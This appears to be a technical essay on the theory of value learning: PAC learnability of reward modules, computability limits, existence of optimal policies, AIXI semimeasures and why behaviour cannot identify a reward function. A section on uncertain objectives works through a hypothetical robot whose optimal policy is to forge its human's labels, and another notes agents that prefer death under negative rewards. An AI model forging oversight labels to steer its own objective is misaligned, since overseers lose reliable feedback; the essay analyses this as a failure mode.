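Guarantees of this kind belong to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The PAC results of Yang and colleagues concern a different task, learning a policy for a known objective. A class of functions is PAC-learnable if one sample size, fixed in advance for a given $e$ and $d$, works for every function in the class. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) cites the standard theorem that, under mild conditions, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its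 VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The class of all computable modules is not PAC-learnable. Its VC dimension is infinite, because any finite table of labels can be written into a program. The figure of 615 labels applies to modules weighted at least $2^{-40}$, whereas a 400-bit module would need 5,606. The learner can't know in advance which figure applies, but if it sets weights by code length, it can calculate a guarantee afterwards from the length of the program it chose.

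### Learners that a computer can run

The halving learner needs the combined weight of all the total programs that return 1, and no machine can even list these programs. A better algorithm would not remove the problem. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal formal method for inductive reasoning. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a proof of a few lines, which applies to rewards as follows.

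For any program that predicts a reward for every history, there is a computable module $g$ whose rewards the program gets wrong at every step if the robot never presses its button. The robot's log after $t$ steps is then $t$ zeros. For this log, $g$ returns the opposite of what the program predicts when given the labels that $g$ assigned to all the shorter logs. For every other log, $g$ returns 0. The module is computable because it only has to run the program and reverse the prediction. If the program gives probabilities instead of definite predictions, $g$ returns a reward to which the program gave a probability of at most 50%.

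E. Mark Gold proved a similar result in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) for learners that name a program after each label. Such a learner succeeds if it eventually names a correct program and never changes it. Gold showed that no computable learner succeeds for all computable 0/1 functions. A computable learner does succeed for all the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. A machine can list programs for all of these functions, so the learner can name the first one that fits the labels so far.

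The program for $g$ is the learner's program plus a fixed number of bits. An ideal learner would therefore make at most about as many mistakes before mastering $g$ as the computable learner's program has bits. It also follows that a computable learner that succeeds on every module of up to a million bits must itself be nearly a million bits long. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2018) asked whether an elegant computable method could be universal at least for large sets of simple sequences. If "elegant" means short, the method's length limits that set.

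Approximating the ideal learner doesn't help either. Its predictions are only limit computable, so at some point the robot has to act on an unfinished approximation. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable learner, which isn't universal. If no program can make that decision, the ideal learner can't be used in practice.

However, the halving method works on any pool whose total programs and weights a machine can handle, such as programs with a time limit. The bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ then holds for every module in the pool, with a small allowance for rounding the weights. The module $g$ for this learner exceeds the time limit on some histories, so it is not in the pool. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't affect a designer who only wants to consider modules that a robot could evaluate in time, although running every program in the pool may still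 be far too slow.

Agarwal and colleagues began the study of PAC learning with computable learners in 2020. *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) distinguishes a version that requires only a computable learner from a stronger one that also requires a program that can calculate a sufficient number of samples. Several definitions of learnability are equivalent in the ordinary theory, but *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) reports that the computable versions are not. A designer also can't always test whether a proposed pool of reward functions is learnable, because Caro proved in *Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) that no general procedure can determine this for classes of functions. The result covers PAC learning and several kinds of learning from one label at a time.

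*Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) studies learners that receive one label at a time and must eventually stop making mistakes. At every step, some function in the pool must fit all the human's labels so far, but it can be a different function each time. The paper describes a pool that a machine can list and an ideal learner can learn, but no computable learner can. Each function in this pool follows a branch of a computable tree for a while and then returns 0 forever. The tree has only countably many infinite branches, so an ideal learner can try them one by one, but at least one of them is uncomputable. The human's labels can follow that branch forever, because some function in the pool will always fit the labels given so far.

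Under these rules, even an ideal learner can't learn the pool of all computable modules. The human could choose every label by coin toss, and at every point some program would fit her labels so far. The bound of one mistake per bit therefore depends on a single computable module fitting all her labels, including future ones.

### Histories that nobody has labelled

To choose between plans, the robot needs to know the rewards of histories that haven't happened. If the human labels only what the robot has done, modules that agree on those labels but differ on other histories keep their relative weights, as the twins in the dogmatic prior did. Leike collects results showing how an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows. To learn the value of a different policy, the agent usually has to explore, which can lead it into traps it can't escape.

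The sample bound has a similar gap, because it limits the average error over histories from the original distribution, whereas a robot looks for histories with high rewards. Suppose that 1 of 1,000 equally likely histories deserves a reward of 1 and the rest deserve 0, but the learner's module gives a reward of 1 to that history and 49 others. The module is wrong on only 4.9% of histories, which is within the 5% limit. But 49 of the 50 histories it rewards deserve 0, so a robot that aims for a reward of 1 may nearly always pursue a history that doesn't deserve it.

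The human can correct this by also labelling the results of the robot's plans. The mistake bound holds for any series of histories, including those the robot brings about by pursuing reward. With exact labels and a 40-bit module, at most 40 plans can end in a history for which the halving learner wrongly predicted a reward of 1. This is a small number if mistakes do little harm, but the robot carries out each of these plans before the human labels the result, and one of them may do permanent harm. The human can prevent this by labelling a description of the planned history before the robot acts, provided the description contains everything that matters to her.

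### When the right function is not in the pool

All the bounds so far assume that the right function is computable. If it isn't, exact labels that cover all histories will eventually rule out every module in the pool. Leike and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the truth is among their hypotheses. When it isn't, how badly the learner does depends on how much structure the labels have.

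Suppose the labels follow the halting module, which gives a reward of 1 at step $t$ if program number $t$ halts. Every computable module is wrong about infinitely many of these labels. If one were wrong about only finitely many, a program could store the corrections and solve the halting problem. Yet an ideal learner makes very few mistakes. Let $N$ be the number of programs that halt among the first $2^{20}$. A program that contains $N$ can run all $2^{20}$ side by side until $N$ have halted. The rest never halt, so it can return the correct reward for the first $2^{20}$ steps, and 0 after that.

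Specifying $N$ takes 21 bits and the exponent 20 takes about 9, so this module is about 30 bits long, plus a fixed overhead. The argument works even if nobody knows $N$, because the module is in the pool anyway. The module fits the first million labels, so the halving learner makes at most one mistake on them per bit of the module. Doubling the number of steps adds only about one bit to the module. If the human chose each label by tossing a coin, the learner would get about half of the million labels wrong.

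A close approximation can also be enough, but only if the learner allows for errors in the labels. A learner that treats labels as exact discards a module at the first disagreement, even if the module is right about 99% of all other histories. If the learner instead assumes that the labels are 90% accurate, the module keeps some weight. The mixture's total loss, measured in bits, then exceeds the module's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the module's prior weight. Sterkenburg proves this dominance bound for any labels.

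For example, suppose a 40-bit module matches 990 of 1,000 labels. It gives a probability of 0.9 to each label it matches (a loss of 0.152 bits) and 0.1 to each of the others (a loss of 3.32 bits). Its total loss is about 184 bits, so the mixture loses at most 184 + 40 = 224 bits. The mixture loses at least 0.152 bits on every label, because none of its modules gives a label more than 90%, and at least 1 bit on every label it predicts wrongly. It can therefore make at most 84 wrong predictions. With 100,000 labels and 1,000 mismatches, the same calculation limits the mixture's error rate to less than 4%, compared with 1% for the module.

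A computable learner can achieve something similar if a machine can list the programs in its pool and all of them are total. Kalociński and Steifer prove in detail that a randomized learner can then limit its expected number of mistakes to the number made by the best program in the pool, plus a term that grows more slowly than the number of labels. They also describe a pool for which a computable learner eventually stops making mistakes if the labels fit the pool, but no computable learner can achieve this bound for arbitrary labels. A program designed for labels that fit may run forever when it gets one that doesn't.

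The human's rule may also be computable for some histories and not for others. Kusum's theorem covers rules that give only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each label. The two limits are equal where the rule is definite, and they are 0 and 1 where it doesn't constrain the label. The predictor's probabilities converge to the permitted range even if no program could generate the remaining labels, so it can learn the definite part of the rule without a complete model of the human's judgments. Outside that part, its predictions may always depend on the prior. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

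## Whether a best policy exists and can be computed

An agent that knows its reward function, or assigns a probability to every candidate, still has to choose a policy, which is a rule that selects an action for every history. Some utility functions have no best policy. Even when a best policy exists, there may be no program that can find it.

### A utility function with no best policy

Wyeth and Hutter give an example that fits the robot and its button. Only the robot's first press is rewarded, and the reward for pressing at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. The robot should certainly press at some point, but whenever it plans to press, waiting one more step would bring a larger reward. Choosing the step at random doesn't help, because postponing every press by one step raises the average reward too. A robot that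 always prefers to wait never presses and gets 0, the worst possible result.

Near-best policies are easy to find. No policy can reach 1, but pressing at step 100 comes within 0.01 of it.

This utility function is lower semicomputable, because a program can output 0 until it reads a press and then switch to $1 - 1/t$. Lower semicomputability is therefore too weak to guarantee that a best policy exists. The function is discontinuous at the log with no presses, because a press after a million zeros raises the utility from 0 to almost 1.

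If the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts, every environment has a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter derive this from the compactness of the space of histories, by an argument similar to one that Lattimore and Hutter used for discounted rewards. In outline:

1. Take a series of policies whose expected utilities approach the lowest number that no policy exceeds. Call this number $V^*$.
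2. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many policies in the series choose the same one. Keep only those. Infinitely many of them also agree on how to respond to every possible first percept, so keep only those, and continue in this way for longer and longer histories.
3. The choices that survive make up a single policy, $\pi^*$. For every $H$, it agrees with infinitely many policies in the series for the first $H$ steps.
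4. By continuity, there is an $H$ for which the first $H$ steps fix the utility to within $\varepsilon$. Two policies that agree for $H$ steps give every beginning of that length the same probability, so their expected utilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$.
5. The expected utility of $\pi^*$ is therefore at least $V^* - \varepsilon$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so $\pi^*$ reaches $V^*$.

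In the button example, the policies in the series are "press at step 1", "press at step 2" and so on, and $\pi^*$ is "never press". Step 4 fails there because no $H$ determines the utility.

A best policy can exist even when the utility function is discontinuous. If the utility is 1 when a press ever occurs and 0 otherwise, the function is discontinuous, but pressing immediately is a best policy. With infinitely many actions, a best policy may not exist even when the utility function is continuous. For example, an agent that can name any positive whole number $n$ for a reward of $1 - 1/n$ has a continuous utility function but no best choice.

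### Hypotheses that stop predicting

To calculate an expected utility, an agent needs probabilities for complete histories, and AIXI's probabilities don't always add up, because its mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts. Such a program defines a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of all the possible next steps can add up to less than the probability of the history so far. For a semimeasure $\nu$ and a history $x$, the missing probability is

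$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next steps. For example, a hypothesis might give the log "1" a probability of 0.8, but give "1, 0" and "1, 1" only 0.3 each. The missing probability after "1" is then 0.2.

Some theorists interpret this 0.2 as the chance that the history ends there, as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this interpretation. The designer must then also assign a utility to every history that ends early.

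Wyeth and Hutter think it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The history continues, but the hypothesis gives no information about how. The 0.2 could belong to any continuation of "1", so the semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing part. To get a single number from this set, they use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility function $u$ is

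$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db.$$

Here $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the utility is at least $b$. It includes the missing probability at $x$ only if every continuation of $x$ has a utility of at least $b$. For a bounded utility function, the integral equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximizes the integral plans for the worst case.

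The two interpretations can recommend different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 under both interpretations. If missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only

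$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

because the agent has a $2^{-t}$ chance of surviving to collect the reward at step $t$. If missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because the environment has no lower reward. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes action 2 worth more than 2/3. The value works out at 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

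If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The Choquet integral then equals the usual value of a policy in the theory of AIXI.

Under the death interpretation, negative rewards make death preferable to survival. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always choosing action 1 then has a value of −2 and always choosing action 2 has a value of −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore harmless only when no probability is missing. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on this suicidal behaviour.

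Neither interpretation has a strong justification. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's failure to predict tends to coincide with an agent's death. They concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. The worst-case approach does have a computational advantage. Under it, a program can approximate the value of the best policy from below if the environment's probabilities can be approximated from below and the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable.

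For the first $n$ steps of each history, the program takes the lowest utility that any continuation could have, multiplies it by a lower bound on the probability of those steps, and adds up the results. Increasing $n$ or improving the bounds can only raise the total. To approximate the value of the best policy, the program does this for more and more policies and keeps the highest total so far.

With negative rewards, the death interpretation breaks this method, because a better lower bound on the probability of a loss lowers the total.

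### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI's own policy is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* using an environment where the reward is 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the first deviation. If AIXI's policy were computable, this environment would be too, and would have some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, so the value it expects from that policy would fall towards 0, while the expected value of deviating would always be at least $w$. At some point AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, a contradiction.

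Its policy is not limit computable in general either, because actions can tie. A program can produce estimates of each action's value that converge to the right number. But if pressing and not pressing are both worth exactly 0.6, which estimate is higher may keep changing. A program that picks the action with the higher estimate may then never settle, because it can't determine that the two are tied and that either would be fine.

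An agent can avoid the problem by accepting a small loss. Its program changes its choice only when the other action's estimate exceeds the current one's by more than some margin. Once both estimates are close enough to their limits, the program settles on an action that is best or nearly best. The margin can shrink from step to step so that the losses don't accumulate. In 2015, Leike and Hutter used near-optimality to prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a limit-computable policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value on every history.

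The table gives the levels at which they place the different agents. A halting oracle answers whether any given program halts.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable |
| AIXI, counting only histories that never end | One level higher still | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

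The top row assumes computable discount weights. The program can then search all plans up to a horizon after which the remaining rewards are worth less than $\varepsilon/2$, and ignore everything later. A mixture of environments with a time limit on every program can also meet the row's conditions, because the mixture can treat a late percept as a fixed default instead of ending the history. A designer who accepts this smaller pool of environments therefore gets a computable near-optimal policy, although the search may take far too long to run.

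The bottom row uses Hutter's original definition of value, which averages the total reward over histories that last until step $m$ and then lets $m$ grow. If a history ends, all its rewards drop out of the average, including those the agent has already received. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this definition differs from the usual one only for semimeasures. Leike and Hutter show that the original definition can make an agent choose badly. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, and another gives a reward of 0.01 and then zero reward forever, the agent chooses the second.

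Settling for near-optimal actions doesn't make AIXI computable. For one specially built universal machine, Leike and Hutter prove that no program can always stay within 1/9 of the best value. The machine gives a large weight to an environment that sometimes offers a choice between a reward of 1/2 forever and a gamble that gives 1 forever if a particular program halts. If that program doesn't halt, the environment never produces another percept after the gamble. An agent that always stayed within the 1/9 margin would solve the halting problem.

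An agent that comes close to AIXI's value also does well only as judged by AIXI's prior, which may be dogmatic. Leike and Hutter therefore adapt an agent by Tor Lattimore that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and otherwise follows AIXI. They give a limit-computable version whose average shortfall from the best available value goes to 0 in every computable environment, provided that the discounting is suitable. The shortfall at each step is measured against the best policy from the current history onward, so it doesn't include value the agent lost by falling into a trap earlier.

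### Learning a policy from samples

Yang and colleagues get a stronger guarantee in a much simpler setting. Their agent knows its objective, which is their term for a utility function. The environment is a finite Markov decision process, in which the agent can see which of finitely many states it is in, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It tries out actions, can return to the starting state at any time, and must then produce a policy.

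An objective is PAC-learnable in this setting if the agent can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best from a limited number of samples. The limit can depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable if the learner can look up its exact values. Uniform continuity means that a single horizon for each precision works for all histories, which follows from continuity when there are finitely many states and actions. They also prove that every computable objective is PAC-learnable by a program, with a limit on the number of computation steps. Both proofs cut the objective off at a horizon:

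1. Find an $H$ for which any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have utilities within $\varepsilon/3$ of each other. For a computable objective, a program can find it.
2. Replace the utility of every history with that of a representative, which has the same first $H$ steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. This changes no utility by more than $\varepsilon/3$.
3. Treat each possible history of up to $H$ steps as a separate state. Pay nothing before step $H$, and then pay the representative's utility.
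4. Apply an existing PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length to find a policy within $\varepsilon/3$ of the best for this new task.

The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for the original objective. The cutoff may overrate the learned policy by $\varepsilon/3$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon/3$, and the algorithm may lose another $\varepsilon/3$. (The paper uses $\varepsilon/2$ and overlooks one of these three errors, but the theorem isn't affected.)

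Their example is a reward machine for an agent on a grid with a goal square and some squares on fire. When the agent is on the goal square and that square isn't on fire, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves from its initial state to another. Rewards can therefore depend on what happened earlier, which the classic guarantees for discounted rewards don't cover. The theorem still applies because the objective is a discounted sum of computable rewards.

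The guarantee can be useless in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 66, step 3 creates more than $10^{85}$ states. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. For a reward machine, a designer can avoid creating so many states by pairing each environment state with each machine state. Module B's machine has two states, so 10 environment states become 20 pairs.

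### Objectives that no number of samples can settle

The result fails for many conditions with no deadline. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions such as "a press eventually occurs" and "no press ever occurs". In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true.

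For example, suppose a door has two buttons. Each press of the first opens the door with probability $p$, and each press of the second locks it permanently with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens. The utility is 1 if the door ever opens. The best policy is to keep pressing the first button, which eventually opens the door with probability 1.

Suppose that $p$ is one in a million and the agent takes 1,000 samples. It will almost certainly see nothing happen, so it can't tell which button is which. Whatever policy it chooses, its chances of success with the buttons as they are and swapped add up to at most 1, so in one of the two cases it succeeds at most half the time. More samples would help for this $p$, but a smaller $p$ would cause the same problem.

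Now let the utility be $0.9^t$ if the door opens after $t$ steps. With $p$ at one in a million, even the right button has an expected utility of at most 0.00001, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. If $p$ is large enough for the choice to matter, a moderate number of samples is enough to tell the buttons apart. The objective is learnable because continuity makes very rare events unimportant.

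Several researchers have replaced LTL formulas with discounted objectives that an agent can learn. Yang and colleagues examine one by Bozkurt and others, which turns the formula into an automaton. The agent gets a small reward whenever the automaton enters an accepting state, and the state determines which of two discount factors applies. Yang and colleagues prove that the objective is computable, and so PAC-learnable, for any fixed discount factors. But its best policy matches that of the original formula only in a limit that no fixed discount factors reach.

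Some discontinuous objectives are still PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues construct one that gives 0 to the single history *abaabaaab…*, in which the runs of *a* keep getting longer, and 1 to every other history. Producing this history takes unlimited memory, so a policy that depends only on the current state has no chance of doing it. Every such policy therefore gets the maximum of 1, and the agent needs no samples. (The paper claims that all policies are equally good here, but one that counts its steps could produce the history that gets 0.) Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, existing PAC-learnable objectives.

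A value learner usually has neither of the advantages that these theorems assume. Its environment may have hidden states, and according to results that Leike and Hutter cite, exact planning in such environments is undecidable in general. The learner may also be unable to reset the world after a mistake. Most importantly, it doesn't know the right objective.

### When the objective is still uncertain

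Dewey's value learner does have one known objective, the probability-weighted average of its candidates,

$$\bar U(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The theorems above apply to $\bar U$ if it is continuous. However, $\bar U$ can be discontinuous even if every candidate is continuous, as the following derivation (not from the cited papers) shows.

Dewey's agent has a last step. For an agent without one, let $P(U \mid h)$ be the limit of the posterior as the history grows. No finite part of the history fixes this limit, because later evidence can always change it. For example, if labels are 90% reliable, 1,000 labels in favour of a candidate multiply its odds by $9^{1000}$, but 1,000 later contrary labels return the odds to their original value.

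Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, $G$ and $N$. Under $G$, the utility increases by $2^{-t}$ for every step $t$ at which the robot leaves the human's label alone. Under $N$, the utility is always 0. Both are continuous. The human's labels always favour $N$, but the robot can replace any of them with a forged label that favours $G$, and it treats both kinds of label as 90% reliable.

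If the robot never forges a label, the probability of $G$ goes to 0, so $\bar U = 0$. If it waits for $n$ steps and then forges every label, the probability of $G$ goes to 1 and $\bar U = 1 - 2^{-n}$. The robot has no best policy, because it can always increase $\bar U$ by waiting longer before it starts forging, but it gets 0 if it waits forever. The same is true of the button that yields $1 - 1/t$. To reach a utility of 1, the robot would have to leave every label alone, and it would then become certain of $N$.

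If the robot's lifetime is fixed, a best policy exists again, but it depends on how long the lifetime is. With 1,000 steps, the best policy is to leave the labels alone for about 430 steps and forge them for the rest, which produces enough forged labels to outweigh the genuine ones.

The failure depends on the mismatch between the robot's forecasts and its reading of the evidence. If both come from one coherent probability distribution, the expected value of $\bar U$ under a policy $\pi$ is

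$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar U(h)] = \sum_U P(U)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(h) \mid U].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the final posterior. Late labels can still reverse the robot's verdict on a particular history, but on average the robot expects them to leave each candidate's probability unchanged. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the candidates are continuous with values between 0 and 1, the five-step proof then works for this sum, so a best policy exists. In the example, a coherent robot would give forged labels no weight, and its best policy would be never to forge. But the theorems of Wyeth and Hutter and of Yang and colleagues guarantee a result in every environment they cover, including ones that the robot's beliefs don't fit, and this guarantee is lost when $\bar U$ is discontinuous.

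Scoring discounted rewards step by step recovers it. The robot uses the posterior at the time of each reward and never revises it:

$$\bar U_{\text{step}}(h) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i P(i \mid h_t)\, r_i(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $r_i$ is the $i$-th module. If rewards are between 0 and 1, discounting limits what later steps can add, whatever the later labels are. The function is therefore continuous, with the same horizons as any other discounted sum. If a program can compute the posteriors and the mixture of rewards, it can compute $\bar U_{\text{step}}$ as well.

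A coherent robot loses nothing from this change, because every policy has the same expected value as when all the rewards are scored with the final posterior. For a robot that trusts its own forged labels, the change guarantees that a best policy exists but doesn't stop the robot from forging. When $G$ and $N$ are scored step by step and each posterior includes the latest label, the best policy is to forge the first label, leave the second alone, and keep alternating.

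## Why behaviour alone does not single out a reward function

A person who labels histories tells the robot what reward each one deserves. If the robot only sees what she does, it has to infer her reward function from her actions, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that her behaviour fits every reward function equally well unless the robot assumes something about how she turns goals into actions. They also argued that a preference for short programs doesn't solve the problem.

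If the robot copied her, it would also copy her mistakes. With her reward function, it could do better than she does and handle situations she has never faced.

### A person who plans perfectly

Some ambiguity remains even if the person always chooses the best action. Besides shifting or rescaling all her rewards, there is a less obvious change that leaves the best actions the same, for which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula

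$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\beta$ is the discount factor, $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $h$ can assign any number to each state. If $h$ is bounded, the added terms cancel over a whole history except for $-h$ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that if people choose better actions more often according to a known formula, their behaviour determines their rewards only up to changes of this kind, however much of it we see.

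Suppose the person with the button doesn't care what happens, so her rewards are all 0. Let the state be the latest log entry, let $\beta$ be 0.9, and let $h$ be 10 after a press and 0 otherwise. Then $r_h$ is 9 for a press after a 0, −1 for a press after a press, −10 for not pressing after a press, and 0 for not pressing after a 0. If the latest entry is 0, every policy has a total discounted reward of 0 under $r_h$. Pressing forever, for example, gives 9 at the first step and −1 at every later step, and the discounted sum of those later rewards is −9.

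But if the button breaks and pressing it no longer changes the log, $r_h$ gives 9 for every press. A robot that had learned $r_h$ would keep pressing the broken button for an imaginary total of 90. Mindermann and Armstrong note that watching a person act optimally in enough different environments removes this ambiguity. It doesn't remove the ambiguity that arises when she makes mistakes.

### Planners and reward functions

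Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

In this setup, the robot has as much evidence as behaviour could provide. It knows the environment and what the person would do in every state, including states that never occur. A state can contain the whole history, so the setup also covers reward modules that read a log.

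Even then, every reward function is compatible with her policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial, but it rules out any method that learns her reward function from behaviour without assumptions about her planner. They combine it with a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others on corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the robot follows, for some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. For example, if pressing is worth either 1 or −1 and not pressing is worth the opposite, a robot that tosses a coin gets 0 on average. That is 1 less than it would get from the right action, while the wrong action would get 2 less.

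Suppose the person wants an even number of presses, which is what module B rewards, and plans one step ahead. Her one quirk is that she never presses twice in a row. She therefore presses if the number of presses so far is odd and the latest entry isn't a press. The table shows five pairs that produce exactly this behaviour, and what a robot without the quirk would do at the next step to maximize each reward function.

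| Pair | Reward function | Planner | Robot's action on log 1 | Robot's action on log 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | B | Maximize, but never press twice in a row | Press | Press |
| Negated | −B | Minimize, but never press twice in a row | Don't press | Don't press |
| Imitation | 1 for the action she would take, 0 for the other | Maximize | Don't press | Press |
| Contrary | −1 for the action she would take, 0 for the other | Minimize | Press | Don't press |
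| Indifferent | Always 0 | Ignore the reward and follow her policy | Either | Either |

On log 1, the person wants to press but doesn't. The intended pair lets the robot correct this mistake, while the imitation pair makes it repeat the mistake. All five pairs predict her actions with certainty, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probabilities, and only the prior can favour the intended pair.

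### What a simplicity prior does

The universal prior extends to pairs of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ by giving each pair a weight of $2^{-K(p,R)}$, where $K(p,R)$ is the complexity of the two together.

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem requires a programming language in which a few operations are cheap. These include applying a planner to a reward function, turning a policy into the imitation reward or the indifferent planner, and negating both members of a pair. They call a language "$c$-reasonable" if their combinations of these operations never add more than $c$ bits. The proof is then short:

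1. Take the simplest pair compatible with $\pi$, and let its program have $k$ bits.
2. Applying the planner to the reward function produces $\pi$.
3. A little more code turns $\pi$ into the imitation, contrary or indifferent pair.
4. Each of these pairs therefore has a complexity of at most $k + c$.

Negating both members of the intended pair also adds at most $c$ bits to its complexity. Negating them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most $c$ bits.

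The theorem still allows the intended pair to be more probable than the others. If $c$ is 20, it could have about a million times the weight of each of them. The size of $c$ matters more here than in learning from labels, because labels eventually outweigh any constant. This person's actions never change the odds between compatible pairs, so a difference of a few bits in the prior is permanent.

A value learner averages over its candidates, and the average of the five reward functions is

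$$(w_{\text{int}} - w_{\text{neg}})\,B + (w_{\text{imi}} - w_{\text{con}})\,R_\pi,$$

where each $w$ is the weight of a pair and $R_\pi$ is the imitation reward. Suppose the intended, negated, imitation and contrary pairs have 14, 16, 15 and 17 bits, so that their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 4 : 1. The coefficients are then 6 for B and 3 for $R_\pi$, and the robot presses on log 1, as it should. In a language that shortens the imitation and contrary pairs by two bits each, the coefficients are 6 and 12, and the robot repeats her mistake. In a language where minimizing is easier to write than maximizing, the coefficient of B may be negative, and the robot tries to keep the number of presses odd.

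A designer could choose a language in which the intended pair is the shortest program. But she would have to know the pair first, and the robot would learn it from her choice of language instead of from the person's behaviour.

### Whether the intended pair is longer

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the intended pair for a real person is considerably more complex than the simplest compatible pair, so that the prior would favour the wrong pairs. They argue that the intended pair has to specify biases in detail, such as why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and between people, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive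 preferences from behaviour, without success.

These are good reasons to think that the intended pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. If her brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program may contain both. The imitation pair would then include the intended pair plus some extra code.

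The intended pair shows where she makes mistakes, which her behaviour alone does not. This extra information needs hardly any extra bits if the shortest program for her behaviour already computes it along the way. Nobody has such a program for a person, so past failures to infer biases from behaviour are weak evidence about what that program contains.

The same argument might also count against using simplicity in physics, where it is a useful guide, because a physicist could describe the world with initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing. However, any division into laws and initial conditions that fits all events predicts them equally well. The robot needs the right division because it will maximize one of the two parts, the reward function. Even if the conjecture is false, the negated pair remains within $c$ bits of the intended one.

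### Speech, brains and running time

The person could say that she wishes she had pressed. But speaking is also an action, so a complete policy includes what she would say, and every compatible pair predicts her remark. The remark supports B only if the robot assumes that she is honest and knows what she wants.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could distinguish between pairs of planner and reward function that behaviour can't. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives an example in which Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. One possible algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both lead her to call, but the first suggests that she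 wants to win and the second that she wants to lose. Inferring her preferences this way requires that the variable that seems to represent her chance of winning really does, which is hard to establish for a brain.

Another appendix considers running time. A prior that penalizes slow programs, such as the speed prior, does not necessarily help, because the indifferent pair runs her policy only once. The imitation and contrary pairs can do the same if the planner is allowed to read the reward function's code, recognize the policy inside it and run that directly. Otherwise, a planner that maximizes the imitation reward has to run her policy once for every available action.

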